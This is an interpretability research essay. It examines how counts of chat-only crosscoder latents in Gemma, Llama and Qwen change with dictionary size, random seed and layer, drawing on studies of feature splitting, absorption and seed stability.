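Five of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma concern refusals. Minder and colleagues tried four of them on the same four prompts. One fires only on a question about building a bomb, and another only on the two prompts that disparage men or French people. A third, for harmful content, fires on three of the prompts, and the fourth, for sensitive content, fires on all four. The fifth latent fires after the model has declined.

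A larger dictionary might split one broad latent into several narrower ones, which interpretability researchers call *feature splitting*. To see why, suppose the chat model declines five equally common kinds of request. When it declines, its activation contains a component of length 1 along a refusal direction shared by all five kinds, and a component of length 0.5 along a direction specific to that kind of request. All six directions are perpendicular to each other, and the base model has none of them.

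The best single latent points mostly along the common direction and leaves an average squared error of 0.20 on the tokens where the model declines. If $m$ latents divide the five kinds of request among them, the error is

$$0.05 \times (5 - m)$$

With five latents, the error is zero. Only one latent is active at a time in every case, so splitting doesn't raise L0. None of the latents has a base decoder, so each has a relative norm difference of 1 and passes Latent Scaling. The same behaviour therefore adds one to the count in one dictionary and five in another, and both counts are correct.

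How far training splits refusals depends on how much latents for other concepts would lower the error. If the chat model refuses on 1% of tokens, each additional refusal latent lowers the average error by 0.0005. A latent for a shared concept that has length 0.5 in both models and occurs on 0.1% of tokens lowers it by the same amount ($2 \times 0.001 \times 0.25$). Training should therefore split refusals further once the dictionary has room for all the shared concepts that lower the error more, even though the chat model hasn't changed.

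Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dedicated feature crosscoders with different amounts of reserved space on real models and listed the politically relevant latents they found. The table shows the number of latents exclusive to Qwen for each China-related topic.

| Entries reserved for Qwen | China-related topics found |
|---|---|
| 1,310 (1%) | 1: government control and protest |
| 3,932 (3%) | 2: communist government, foreign lending |
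| about 6,550 (5%) | 6: dissent, Hong Kong, Taiwan, foreign lending, Falun Gong, origins of COVID-19 |

This looks like splitting, although the broad latent may never have covered some of the narrow topics. Two other runs at 5% produced only three topics each, so the amount of reserved space isn't the only influence.

Splitting raises the count, but a related effect called *feature absorption* can lower it. In absorption, a latent for a specific concept partly replaces the latent for a more general one. Suppose both models have a concept for weapons, and only the chat model has a concept for declining to give weapon instructions, which never occurs without the weapons concept. An accurate dictionary would use a shared latent for weapons and a chat-only latent for declining, and both would be active when the model declines.

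Sparsity is better served when the specific latent represents both concepts on those tokens and the weapons latent stays inactive, because this uses one active latent instead of two. With concepts of length 1, it also reduces the L1 penalty from 3 to about 2.4. The specific latent's base decoder now has length 1 because it has to reconstruct the weapons concept in the base model, and its chat decoder has length $\sqrt{2}$. Its relative norm difference is 0.65, far below the cut-off of 0.9, so a concept that chat training did add is not counted.

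A larger dictionary has more room for specific latents, and so more opportunities for absorption. Splitting and absorption have opposite effects on the count, and we cannot tell from this argument alone which effect is stronger.

### From 16,384 to 73,728 latents in Gemma

Minder and colleagues classified the latents of the two L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B by the same rule, so the two dictionary sizes can be compared on a real model pair.

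| Class | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Growth | Share of smaller | Share of larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 265 | 3,176 | 12.0 times | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Base-only | 98 | 1,437 | 14.7 times | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Shared | 14,652 | 53,569 | 3.7 times | 89.4% | 72.7% |
| No class | 1,369 | 15,546 | 11.4 times | 8.4% | 21.1% |
| All | 16,384 | 73,728 | 4.5 times | 100% | 100% |

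The number of shared latents grew more slowly than the dictionary, while every other class grew much faster, as expected if a small dictionary fills up with shared latents first. But the simple model of competition gave roughly proportional growth over most of its range, so either chat-only concepts are mostly rare or something else contributed to the twelvefold growth.

Several other things also changed between the two crosscoders, including the use of Gemma's chat template, the web text, L0 and the amount of training per latent. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues report in *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (2024) that they trained the smaller crosscoder on 400 million activations, or about 24,000 per latent. The larger one was trained on 200 million tokens twice, or about 5,400 per latent. If exclusive concepts emerge late in training on real models, as they did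 with the artificial data, longer training might have raised the larger crosscoder's count further. The shorter training would then make the growth look too small, though the missing template would have the opposite effect.

The L1 penalty could also have inflated the growth through Latent Decoupling. A decoupled pair uses two dictionary entries instead of the one a shared latent needs. The extra entry matters less in a larger dictionary, so decoupled pairs should become more common as the dictionary grows. Each pair adds to both exclusive classes, and both did rise steeply.

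In the larger crosscoder, 1,044 of the 3,176 chat-only latents are not false by Latent Scaling's 0.6 rule. Even if all 265 in the smaller crosscoder were genuine, the number of genuine latents would have grown 3.9 times, slightly less than the dictionary grew. If only a third of the 265 were genuine, as in the larger crosscoder, their number would again have grown twelvefold. Applying the same rule to the smaller crosscoder, using the released weights, would narrow this range.

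A dictionary can also have far more latents than it uses. *Cross-Model Crosscoder*, a model card by caiovicentino1, describes a BatchTopK crosscoder with a $k$ of 100, trained on the same Gemma models and layer as the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. Both dictionaries have 73,728 latents, but 31,625 of caiovicentino1's were dead, which left a much smaller usable dictionary. Another 39,711 were shared and only 3 were chat-only, compared with 134 chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. Dead latents cannot explain the whole gap, because 57% of the dictionary was still live while the chat-only count was 98% lower. Training on only 100 million tokens and rescaling each model's activations separately may also have contributed. This is one developer's model card and deserves little weight on its own.

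### Counts, shares and size sweeps

An exponent makes it easier to compare growth across sizes. If a dictionary of size $D_1$ has $N_1$ chat-only latents and one of size $D_2$ has $N_2$, the exponent is

$$b = \frac{\ln(N_2 / N_1)}{\ln(D_2 / D_1)}$$

The absolute count is stable if $b$ is 0, and the share of the dictionary is stable if $b$ is 1. For the two Gemma crosscoders $b$ is 1.65, so neither is stable. The share changed less, rising by a factor of 2.7 while the count rose by a factor of 12, but a single confounded comparison is not enough to show that using the share reliably corrects for size.

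The ratio of chat-only to base-only latents changed least, from 2.7 to 2.2. This agrees with the artificial data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, where the balance between the models followed the true proportions. But the ratio isn't stable under other changes. It is 27 in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, based on just five base-only latents.

A measure of behaviour may be steadier than any count. In the patching test by Dumas and colleagues, a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents did almost as well as their main one. Patching could therefore be a better way than counting latents to find out how much of chat training a dictionary captures.

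A useful size sweep for Gemma 2 2B would use dictionaries of 18,432, 36,864, 73,728 and 147,456 latents, which are 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the activation dimension. All runs should use the same stored activations, chat template, rescaling and $k$. Larger dictionaries tend to need a higher L0, so the largest run is worth repeating with a higher $k$. Minder and colleagues estimate 10 hours of training for 73,728 latents, and training time grows roughly in proportion to size, so the four basic runs would take about 38 hours on an A100. Each size also needs several seeds.

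For every run, the report should give the numbers of live, chat-only, base-only, shared and unclassified latents, and the number of chat-only latents that pass Latent Scaling. It should also plot the chat-only count during training, because if the count is still rising when training stops, a larger dictionary may just be further from convergence. Firing rates can help show whether the smaller dictionaries were too small. If chat-only latents fire less often as the dictionary grows, until they resemble shared ones, the smaller dictionaries probably had too few latents for the features they had to represent.

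The sweep should also test for splitting by matching each chat-only latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in the smaller one whose chat decoder is most similar in direction. In the refusal example, each of the five narrow latents has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the broad latent, so all five would match it. A latent with no close match is more likely to represent something the smaller dictionary missed. If a chat-only latent matches one that was shared in the smaller dictionary, Latent Decoupling is a possible cause, and Latent Scaling can check for it. Latents that match the same broad latent can then be counted as one, and this grouped count should rise more slowly than the count of individual latents if much of the growth comes from splitting.

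## Repeating the run with different random seeds

Training a crosscoder starts from random weights, so a different seed gives a different dictionary even when the models, text and settings stay the same. The published chat-only counts for Claude, Gemma and Llama each come from a single run. No published count for these base-chat pairs has been repeated over several seeds, so neither 134 nor 3,176 has a margin of error. The closest result to a repeat of the 134 is caiovicentino1's count of 3, but that crosscoder also had shorter training and different rescaling. Fujisawa and Kondo describe variant-specific latents as stable across seeds, but they compared a base model with a version trained on mathematics. Most other evidence on the effect of seeds comes from dictionaries trained on a single model.

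Repeating the run with a different seed can show whether the number of chat-only latents stays the same and whether the same latents come back. These are separate questions, as an invented example with three runs illustrates.

| Chat-only latent for | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | yes | yes | yes |
| The end of the user's turn | yes | yes | yes |
| Questions about the model's feelings | yes | yes | no |
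| False statements by the user | yes | no | yes |
| Requests to rewrite a text | no | yes | no |
| Unclear instructions | no | no | yes |
| Count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The count is 4 every time, yet only two of the six latents appear in all three runs.

The same thing can happen at the scale of real counts. Suppose candidate concept $i$ becomes a chat-only latent in a fraction $p_i$ of runs, independently of the other candidates. Then

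$$\text{average count} = \sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i), \qquad \text{share that returns} \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where the last quantity is the share of one run's list that appears again in another run. If 447 candidates each have a 30% chance, the average count is 134 with a standard deviation of about 10. The count would typically vary by only 7%, while 70% of the list changed. For an average of 3,176, the count would vary by 1.5%. Real runs may vary more, because one that converges badly could lose many latents at once, but a steady count is clearly weak evidence for a steady list.

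The count can also change when both runs find the same features. If a latent's chat decoder has length 1 and its base decoder has length 0.19 in one run and 0.21 in the next, its relative norm difference falls from 0.905 to 0.895, below the 0.9 cutoff, and it is no longer counted. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma is vulnerable to this because all of its 134 chat-only latents score between 0.9 and 0.953.

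### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one run doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers usually compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then pair up latents across runs and call a pair a *seed match* if its similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

The simplest way to pair them is to give each latent its nearest neighbour in the other run. Several latents can then claim the same partner. A one-to-one assignment, usually computed with the Hungarian algorithm, prevents this by choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here is a case where the two methods disagree:

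| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Latent A2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Both A1 and A2 have B1 as their nearest neighbour, so both have a match at a threshold of 0.7. The one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.90 + 0.20 is more than 0.30 + 0.75. Under this assignment, only A1 has a match. Such cases seem to be rare. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on SAEs for the small language model GPT-2, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

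A common threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size, so a match at 0.7 is not a coincidence. But it's a loose match, since just under half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. In the earlier refusal example, each latent combined a common refusal direction with a weaker one for a particular kind of request. Two such latents for different kinds of request have a similarity of 0.8, so at a threshold of 0.7, a latent for refusing bomb instructions in one run could match a latent for refusing insults in the next. A threshold of 0.9 would separate them, but would also reject pairs that differ only because of noise in training.

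The choice of threshold matters more when many pairs have similarities close to it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, which makes the exact threshold less important. Chat-only latents may not separate as clearly, so a researcher should plot their similarities before relying on 0.7.

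For a crosscoder, it makes sense to match latents across seeds by their chat decoders, because a chat-only latent's base decoder is too short to have a reliable direction. The comparison should also check whether the matching latent is still classed as chat-only. A chat-only latent from one run can have a chat-only match in another run, a match with the same chat decoder but a longer base decoder, or no match. The second outcome reproduces the direction but not the finding that it belongs only to the chat model.

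### How much of a dictionary comes back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Their main SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They used TopK, which keeps exactly $k$ latents active on every token, whereas BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per token.

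Their matching rule was fairly strict. They ran the one-to-one assignment separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted two latents as a match only if both runs paired them with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of the latents in one SAE had a match in the other. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% did.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% (0.58^8) would have no match. Latents must therefore differ widely in how often they recur, from almost never to almost always.

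A latent can be interpretable even if it has no match in another run. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where it fired. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. So a second run might not find a chat-only latent, even if it has a clear description.

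Longer training increased the overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens for 32,768 latents, or about 244,000 tokens per latent, while Minder and colleagues used about 5,400 per latent for their large Gemma crosscoders. The Gemma lists of new features could therefore well be less repeatable than the SAE figures suggest, though SAEs and crosscoders differ too much for a firm prediction.

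### The penalty that helps may also hurt

Paulo and Belrose also found that GPT-2 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more latents that matched across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found matches for more than 90% of latents in GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty, although those dictionaries were smaller.

BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only latents that L1 produces, but it belongs to the same family as TopK, so its list may change more from run to run. A researcher counting these latents could be choosing between a repeatable list with many errors and one with fewer errors that depends partly on the random seed.

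The choice may be less stark than that, because L1 has its own repeatability problem in crosscoders. With Latent Decoupling, the random seed could determine whether a concept is represented by one shared latent or by a pair of separate latents, one for each model. The chat decoder vector points the same way in both solutions, so any cosine similarity test would match the latents across runs, even though the latent would be chat-only in one run and shared in the other. An SAE experiment cannot detect this, because an SAE has only one decoder vector per latent.

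Finding a latent under ten seeds also doesn't show that it is new to the chat model, so it still needs to be checked with Latent Scaling. Because Complete Shrinkage follows from the L1 loss itself, it should remove the base decoder for the same weak concepts in run after run.

A *transcoder* is a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, in this case an MLP layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders with 262,000 latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 latents had a match in a second run, compared with 28,000 with TopK in the same training code. At first glance, this seems to strengthen the case against TopK.

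But 202,000 of the JumpReLU latents were live, compared with 83,000 of the TopK ones. If dead latents rarely match, about a third of the live latents matched with each activation rule. The other TopK training code kept 259,000 latents alive but produced only 21,000 matches, or 8%. Sparsity also differed, with an L0 of about 30 for JumpReLU and 64 for TopK. Training details can evidently matter as much as the activation rule, and the share of latents that match means little without the number of dead latents.

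Shabalin and Piotrowski found one reason why the seed leaves such a mark. In their TopK transcoders, many latents ended training close to their random starting direction. Among those that did not copy a single neuron of the MLP, the median similarity between the trained encoder vector and its starting value was 0.48, and some exceeded 0.8. If two latents in different runs each keep a similarity $s$ to their own random start, and the starts are unrelated, their similarity to each other cannot normally exceed

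$$1 - s^2$$

This is 0.77 for $s = 0.48$ but falls below 0.7 once $s$ passes 0.55. Latents that have moved less than that from their starting direction will rarely have a match, whatever features the model contains. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents had turned well away from their starting direction.

Overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose raised $k$, the number of active latents. The evidence on mixed concepts suggested trying a $k$ of 200 instead of 100 for Gemma. That change might make individual latents purer but the list of new features less repeatable. Researchers who run only one seed per value of $k$ could mistake one effect for the other.

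### Larger dictionaries have a smaller share of matches

Two studies from 2026 measured feature matches between seeds at several dictionary sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on Gemini Embedding 2, which turns a whole text into one vector. They used one extra seed at each of three sizes and matched decoder vectors one to one at a threshold of 0.7. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with a $k$ of 64 and required both encoder and decoder to match.

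| Dictionary | Latents | Seed matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, SAE | 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| | 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| | 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, transcoder | 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| | 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
| | 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| | 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| | 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

The share falls in both studies, as it did when Paulo and Belrose enlarged their SAEs. The number of matches still rises in both, but by different amounts. The SAE with 32,768 latents has five times as many matches as the one with 4,096. The transcoder with a million latents has little more than twice as many as the one with 32,000, and almost all of that increase occurs by 256,000 latents.

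Peng and colleagues see their results as evidence that a model has a definite set of basic features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common of these, and a larger one recovers more. Rare features near the limit of what the dictionary can hold would then account for many of the differences between runs. Consistent with this, about 73% of the latents in their 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. The alternate seed gave almost the same percentage. Common latents were more likely than rare ones to persist across sizes.

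Paulo and Belrose draw nearly the opposite lesson, that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up the activations and not a list of the model's true features. The transcoder results fit this view better. Most of the transcoder latents that reappeared in a second run copied single neurons, at least in transcoders with up to 256,000 latents. As latents were added, the number of matches levelled off close to 20,480, which is the layer's 10,240 neurons with positive and negative activations counted separately.

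Neither result applies directly to a crosscoder for Gemma. Embeddings describe whole texts, not single tokens, and Peng and colleagues doubled $k$ from 32 to 64 at their largest size, which may have lowered the share. Transcoders model the MLP and can copy the directions of its neurons, but the crosscoders for Gemma read the activations between layers, where there are no such neurons. Still, the share fell as dictionary size grew in all three studies. If chat-only latents behave like the rest, a larger dictionary will contain more of them, but each new one will be less likely to reappear with a different seed.

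### Stable latents and reproducible subspaces

Two runs can show that a latent returned once, but not how often it would return. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

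The average was about 75%, far above the 42% for Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and compared only decoder vectors, which probably explains part of the gap. Most latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and few lay in between. They call a latent *stable* if it returns in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it returns in at most 5%.

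The stable latents contributed far more to the reconstruction than the unstable ones. The researchers removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. The larger number more than made up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate (0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, whereas removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The model's next-token predictions followed the same pattern when the researchers fed the altered reconstructions back into it.

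Stable and unstable latents also differed in content. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

These patterns give conflicting evidence about whether chat-only latents are stable across seeds. Those in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder fire unusually often, which is typical of stable latents. But 40% of them fire mainly on template tokens, and formatting triggers are more typical of unstable latents. Only training the crosscoder repeatedly with different seeds can show how stable they are.

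An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose the chat model adds three perpendicular directions to its activations. One run learns decoder vectors along exactly these directions, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another run learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

These are also perpendicular and have length 1. The highest similarity between a vector from the first run and one from the second is 0.67, so there are no matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet the count of chat-only latents is three in both runs, and the two sets of vectors span the same three-dimensional space but point in different directions within it.

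Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in their SAEs. They trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable latents from the decoder vectors of one run, and it worked about equally well on other runs. Unstable decoder vectors occupied about 59% to 65% of the total dimensions, measured by effective dimension, compared with 80% for stable ones. That is still a large part of the space, so this result only roughly shows where the instability lies. In artificial data where the true features lay in a low-dimensional space, their SAEs recovered the space but not the individual features.

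The same idea suggests a better test for chat-only latents than matching them one by one. A researcher could take the space spanned by all the chat-only decoder vectors from one run and measure what share of each chat-only vector's squared length from another run lies inside it. In the example, the share is 100% for all three vectors. For Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 134 vectors span at most 134 of 2,304 dimensions, so a random vector would have only about 6% of its squared length inside, and a high share would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would be useless for the L1 crosscoder, because its 3,176 vectors can span the whole space.

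### Five crosscoder runs on Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken provide direct evidence from crosscoders, though for two chat models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained five dedicated feature crosscoders on this pair. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their seed. The other two reserved 1% and 3%.

| Model-exclusive latent | Three seeds at 5% | Runs at 1% and 3% | All five |
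|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (Qwen) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Narrower pro-China narratives (Qwen) | 2 each | 0 or 1 | 2–3 |

The broad latent for alignment with the party appeared in every run, and it strongly affects behaviour. Unmodified Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction made it produce propaganda, and subtracting the direction made it answer more truthfully. A similar latent appeared when the researchers compared a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, so the finding held for a different model pair as well as for different seeds.

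Latents for narrower topics, such as Taiwan's sovereignty or Hong Kong's status, appeared less consistently. A researcher who trained only one crosscoder at 5% could have published a list that lacked some of them, without any sign that they were missing. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in both smaller partitions but was missing from one of the three larger ones.

Three seeds give only a rough idea of how often a latent returns. A latent that appears in 37% of runs would turn up in all three about one time in twenty. Appearing in two of three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 98%. The runs at 1% and 3% add some support, but they aren't pure repeats because they also changed the amount of reserved space.

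### Starting from a trained dictionary

One way to reduce the influence of the seed is not to start from random weights. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied how language models change when further training teaches them to handle images. They took an SAE already trained on the original language model and continued training it on activations from the image-capable version. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could compare its decoder vector before and after:

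$$c_f = \cos\left(d_f^{\text{before}},\, d_f^{\text{after}}\right)$$

A low value means the latent now points in a new direction. The comparison works only if latent 500 is still the same latent afterwards, which the researchers checked by matching the whole dictionary.

They also trained an SAE from random weights on the image-capable version of one model, using the same data and settings. Without a common starting point, they could not compare latents by index, so they ranked the latents by how much more often each fired on spatial questions. The top ten fired on every spatial example, but removing them barely changed accuracy on spatial questions. Removing the latents selected using the SAE that started from trained weights lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

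This method should also give more consistent results across seeds. Two runs that start from the same trained dictionary have the same initial weights, so they differ only in things like the order of the text. Reconstruction is also already good at the start, so training should change most latents less. This is an inference from how the method works, and confirming it would require an experiment with several seeds.

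Starting both runs from the same trained dictionary makes them agree more, but both also inherit that dictionary's arbitrary quirks. The starting point can have a strong effect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder vectors along the MLP's neurons, 92% still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 that all of these SAEs started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between SAEs for neighbouring layers may come from the common start. Anyone who reports a repeatable list from a trained starting point should therefore repeat the procedure with a second, independently trained base dictionary.

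To make an SAE's starting point depend less on any single run, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the vectors that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE of the usual size. In GPT-2, after brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

Both approaches would need care with the base decoder in a crosscoder. If each latent starts with the same decoder vector for both models, every latent starts as shared, with a relative norm difference of 0.5. Chat-only latents would then emerge only if training shortened the base decoder vector, and BatchTopK applies little pressure to shorten it when the latent still helps reconstruct the base model's activations. Such a crosscoder might find the same few chat-only latents under every seed while missing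 much of what chat training added. Starting part of the dictionary from random weights would let new latents form, but the seed would again influence the very latents the researcher wants to count.

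## Choosing the layer

The published chat-only counts for Claude, Gemma and Llama each come from a single layer in or near the middle of the model. A crosscoder trained on another layer could give a quite different count. Adding up counts from several layers would not give a total for the whole model, because a feature that lasts for ten layers would be counted ten times.

### One place with two names

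All the Gemma 2 2B counts come from the activations after the 14th of the model's 26 layers, or blocks. Each block reads a running total, called the *residual stream*, and adds to it, so the output of one block is the input of the next. With blocks numbered from zero, these activations are the output of block 13 and the input of block 14. Minder and colleagues call this place layer 13, and Kissane and colleagues call it layer 14.

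Both teams' L1 crosscoders have more chat-only than base-only latents. The crosscoders read the same activations, so their agreement is not evidence about other layers. Stating how many blocks the activations have passed through would also keep readers from assuming that two studies mean the same place when they use the same layer number.

Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only the middle layers of small models, so the Llama counts almost certainly come from middle layers too. They chose those layers for their rich representations, but that doesn't show that chat training changed them more than other layers.

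The content of middle layers may also differ between models of different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, and grouped the layers by the latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a group separate from those of the two larger models. The analysis was very preliminary, but if the same is true of Llama, the BatchTopK counts of 17 for the 1B model and 97 for the 8B model come from layers with different kinds of content.

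### What chat training changes at each depth

Let $h_0$ be the vector that enters the first block and $u_m$ what block $m$ adds, now counting from one. After $\ell$ blocks, the difference between the chat and base activations is

$$h_\ell^{\text{chat}} - h_\ell^{\text{base}} = \left(h_0^{\text{chat}} - h_0^{\text{base}}\right) + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} \left(u_m^{\text{chat}} - u_m^{\text{base}}\right)$$

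The Gemma crosscoders read the activations after 14 blocks, so they cannot detect anything that chat training changed only in the last 12 blocks. But the count of new features does not necessarily rise with depth, because a later block can remove a difference that an earlier one introduced.

Minder and colleagues summarize older studies, many of them on BERT-type models, which found that fine-tuning changed mainly the upper layers. BERT fills in missing words, and researchers typically fine-tuned it for narrow tasks such as classifying sentences. Training a model to hold conversations is a much broader change, so the pattern may not carry over to chat models.

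The Gemma results rule out the extreme version of this pattern, in which chat training changes only the last 12 blocks. In that case, the two models would have identical activations where the crosscoders read them. But at least 125 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents pass Latent Scaling, and feeding base activations into the chat model at this point clearly changes its predictions. So part of what chat training added is already present just past the middle of the model. These results don't show how much the upper blocks add.

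Some of the difference between Llama's base and chat versions exists before the first block, because their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) are very different for some template tokens. Replacing several of those tokens with ordinary text, as Minder and colleagues did, should keep most of this difference out of the Llama counts.

Repeating the patching experiment at every depth would measure the change directly. Feeding base activations into the chat model before the first block should hardly affect its predictions unless the embeddings differ, while feeding them in after the last block should make its predictions nearly match the base model's. Between these points, the depths where the predictions move fastest away from the chat model's original ones would show where the changes that affect behaviour enter. The test needs no dictionary, so its result cannot depend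 on dictionary size, sparsity or seed.

The choice of layer also limits what "new" can mean. Suppose it takes the base model 17 blocks to detect that a user wants a summary, and chat training reduces this to 14. A crosscoder at 14 blocks finds a chat-only latent, and Latent Scaling confirms it, because the base activations lack the concept there. A crosscoder at 17 blocks finds a shared latent, because chat training only made an existing concept appear earlier. A count from one layer can therefore show only that the base model lacks a direction *at that layer*.

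### Repeatability by depth

The share of a dictionary's latents that reappear under a new random seed also depends on the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with several seeds at three layers of three models. As before, a latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
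|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

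Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that instability generally falls with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma, but not in some Pythia settings. For Gemma, the decline is clear with 16,384 latents but absent with 65,536, which is much closer to the 73,728 latents in the large Gemma crosscoders.

The figures for stable latents are less encouraging for the published counts. At every dictionary size tested, including 32,768, Gemma's stable share was lowest at layer 12, next to the layer that all the Gemma crosscoders use. Layer 12 is less than three percentage points below layer 18 in the largest dictionary, which may be noise, but it is about ten points below layer 7 at every size. These percentages describe whole dictionaries trained on one model, and the few chat-only latents in a crosscoder could behave differently.

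Lower repeatability can make one layer appear to have more new features than another. For example, two layers might each yield an average of 134 chat-only latents per run. At the first, 149 candidate concepts each have a 90% chance of appearing in a run. At the second, as in the earlier seed example, 447 candidates each have a 30% chance. Merging the lists from three seeds would give about 149 latents at the first layer and 294 at the second.

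A layer comparison needs several seeds at each layer because counts vary between runs at the same layer. In the 30% example, the count has a standard deviation of about 10, so two runs at the same layer would differ by 27 or more about one time in twenty. A count of 134 at one layer and 160 at another would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why counts from different layers cannot be added

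Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the problem with three features. Two are already present at some layer, the model combines them into a third over the next few layers, and all three then persist. Separate SAEs at each layer would find 13 features, because the first two each appear at five layers and the third at three (2 × 5 + 3 = 13).

If $N_\ell$ is the count at layer $\ell$, $C$ the number of distinct features and $\bar{T}$ the average number of layers at which a feature appears, then

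$$\sum_\ell N_\ell = C\,\bar{T}$$

Suppose each of Gemma's 26 layers had 134 chat-only latents. The total would be 3,484 latents, but only about 350 distinct features if each feature spanned ten layers.

Such persistence seems to be common. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer, and the vectors became shorter, often gradually, before and after it. Many latents had substantial decoder vectors in most or even all layers.

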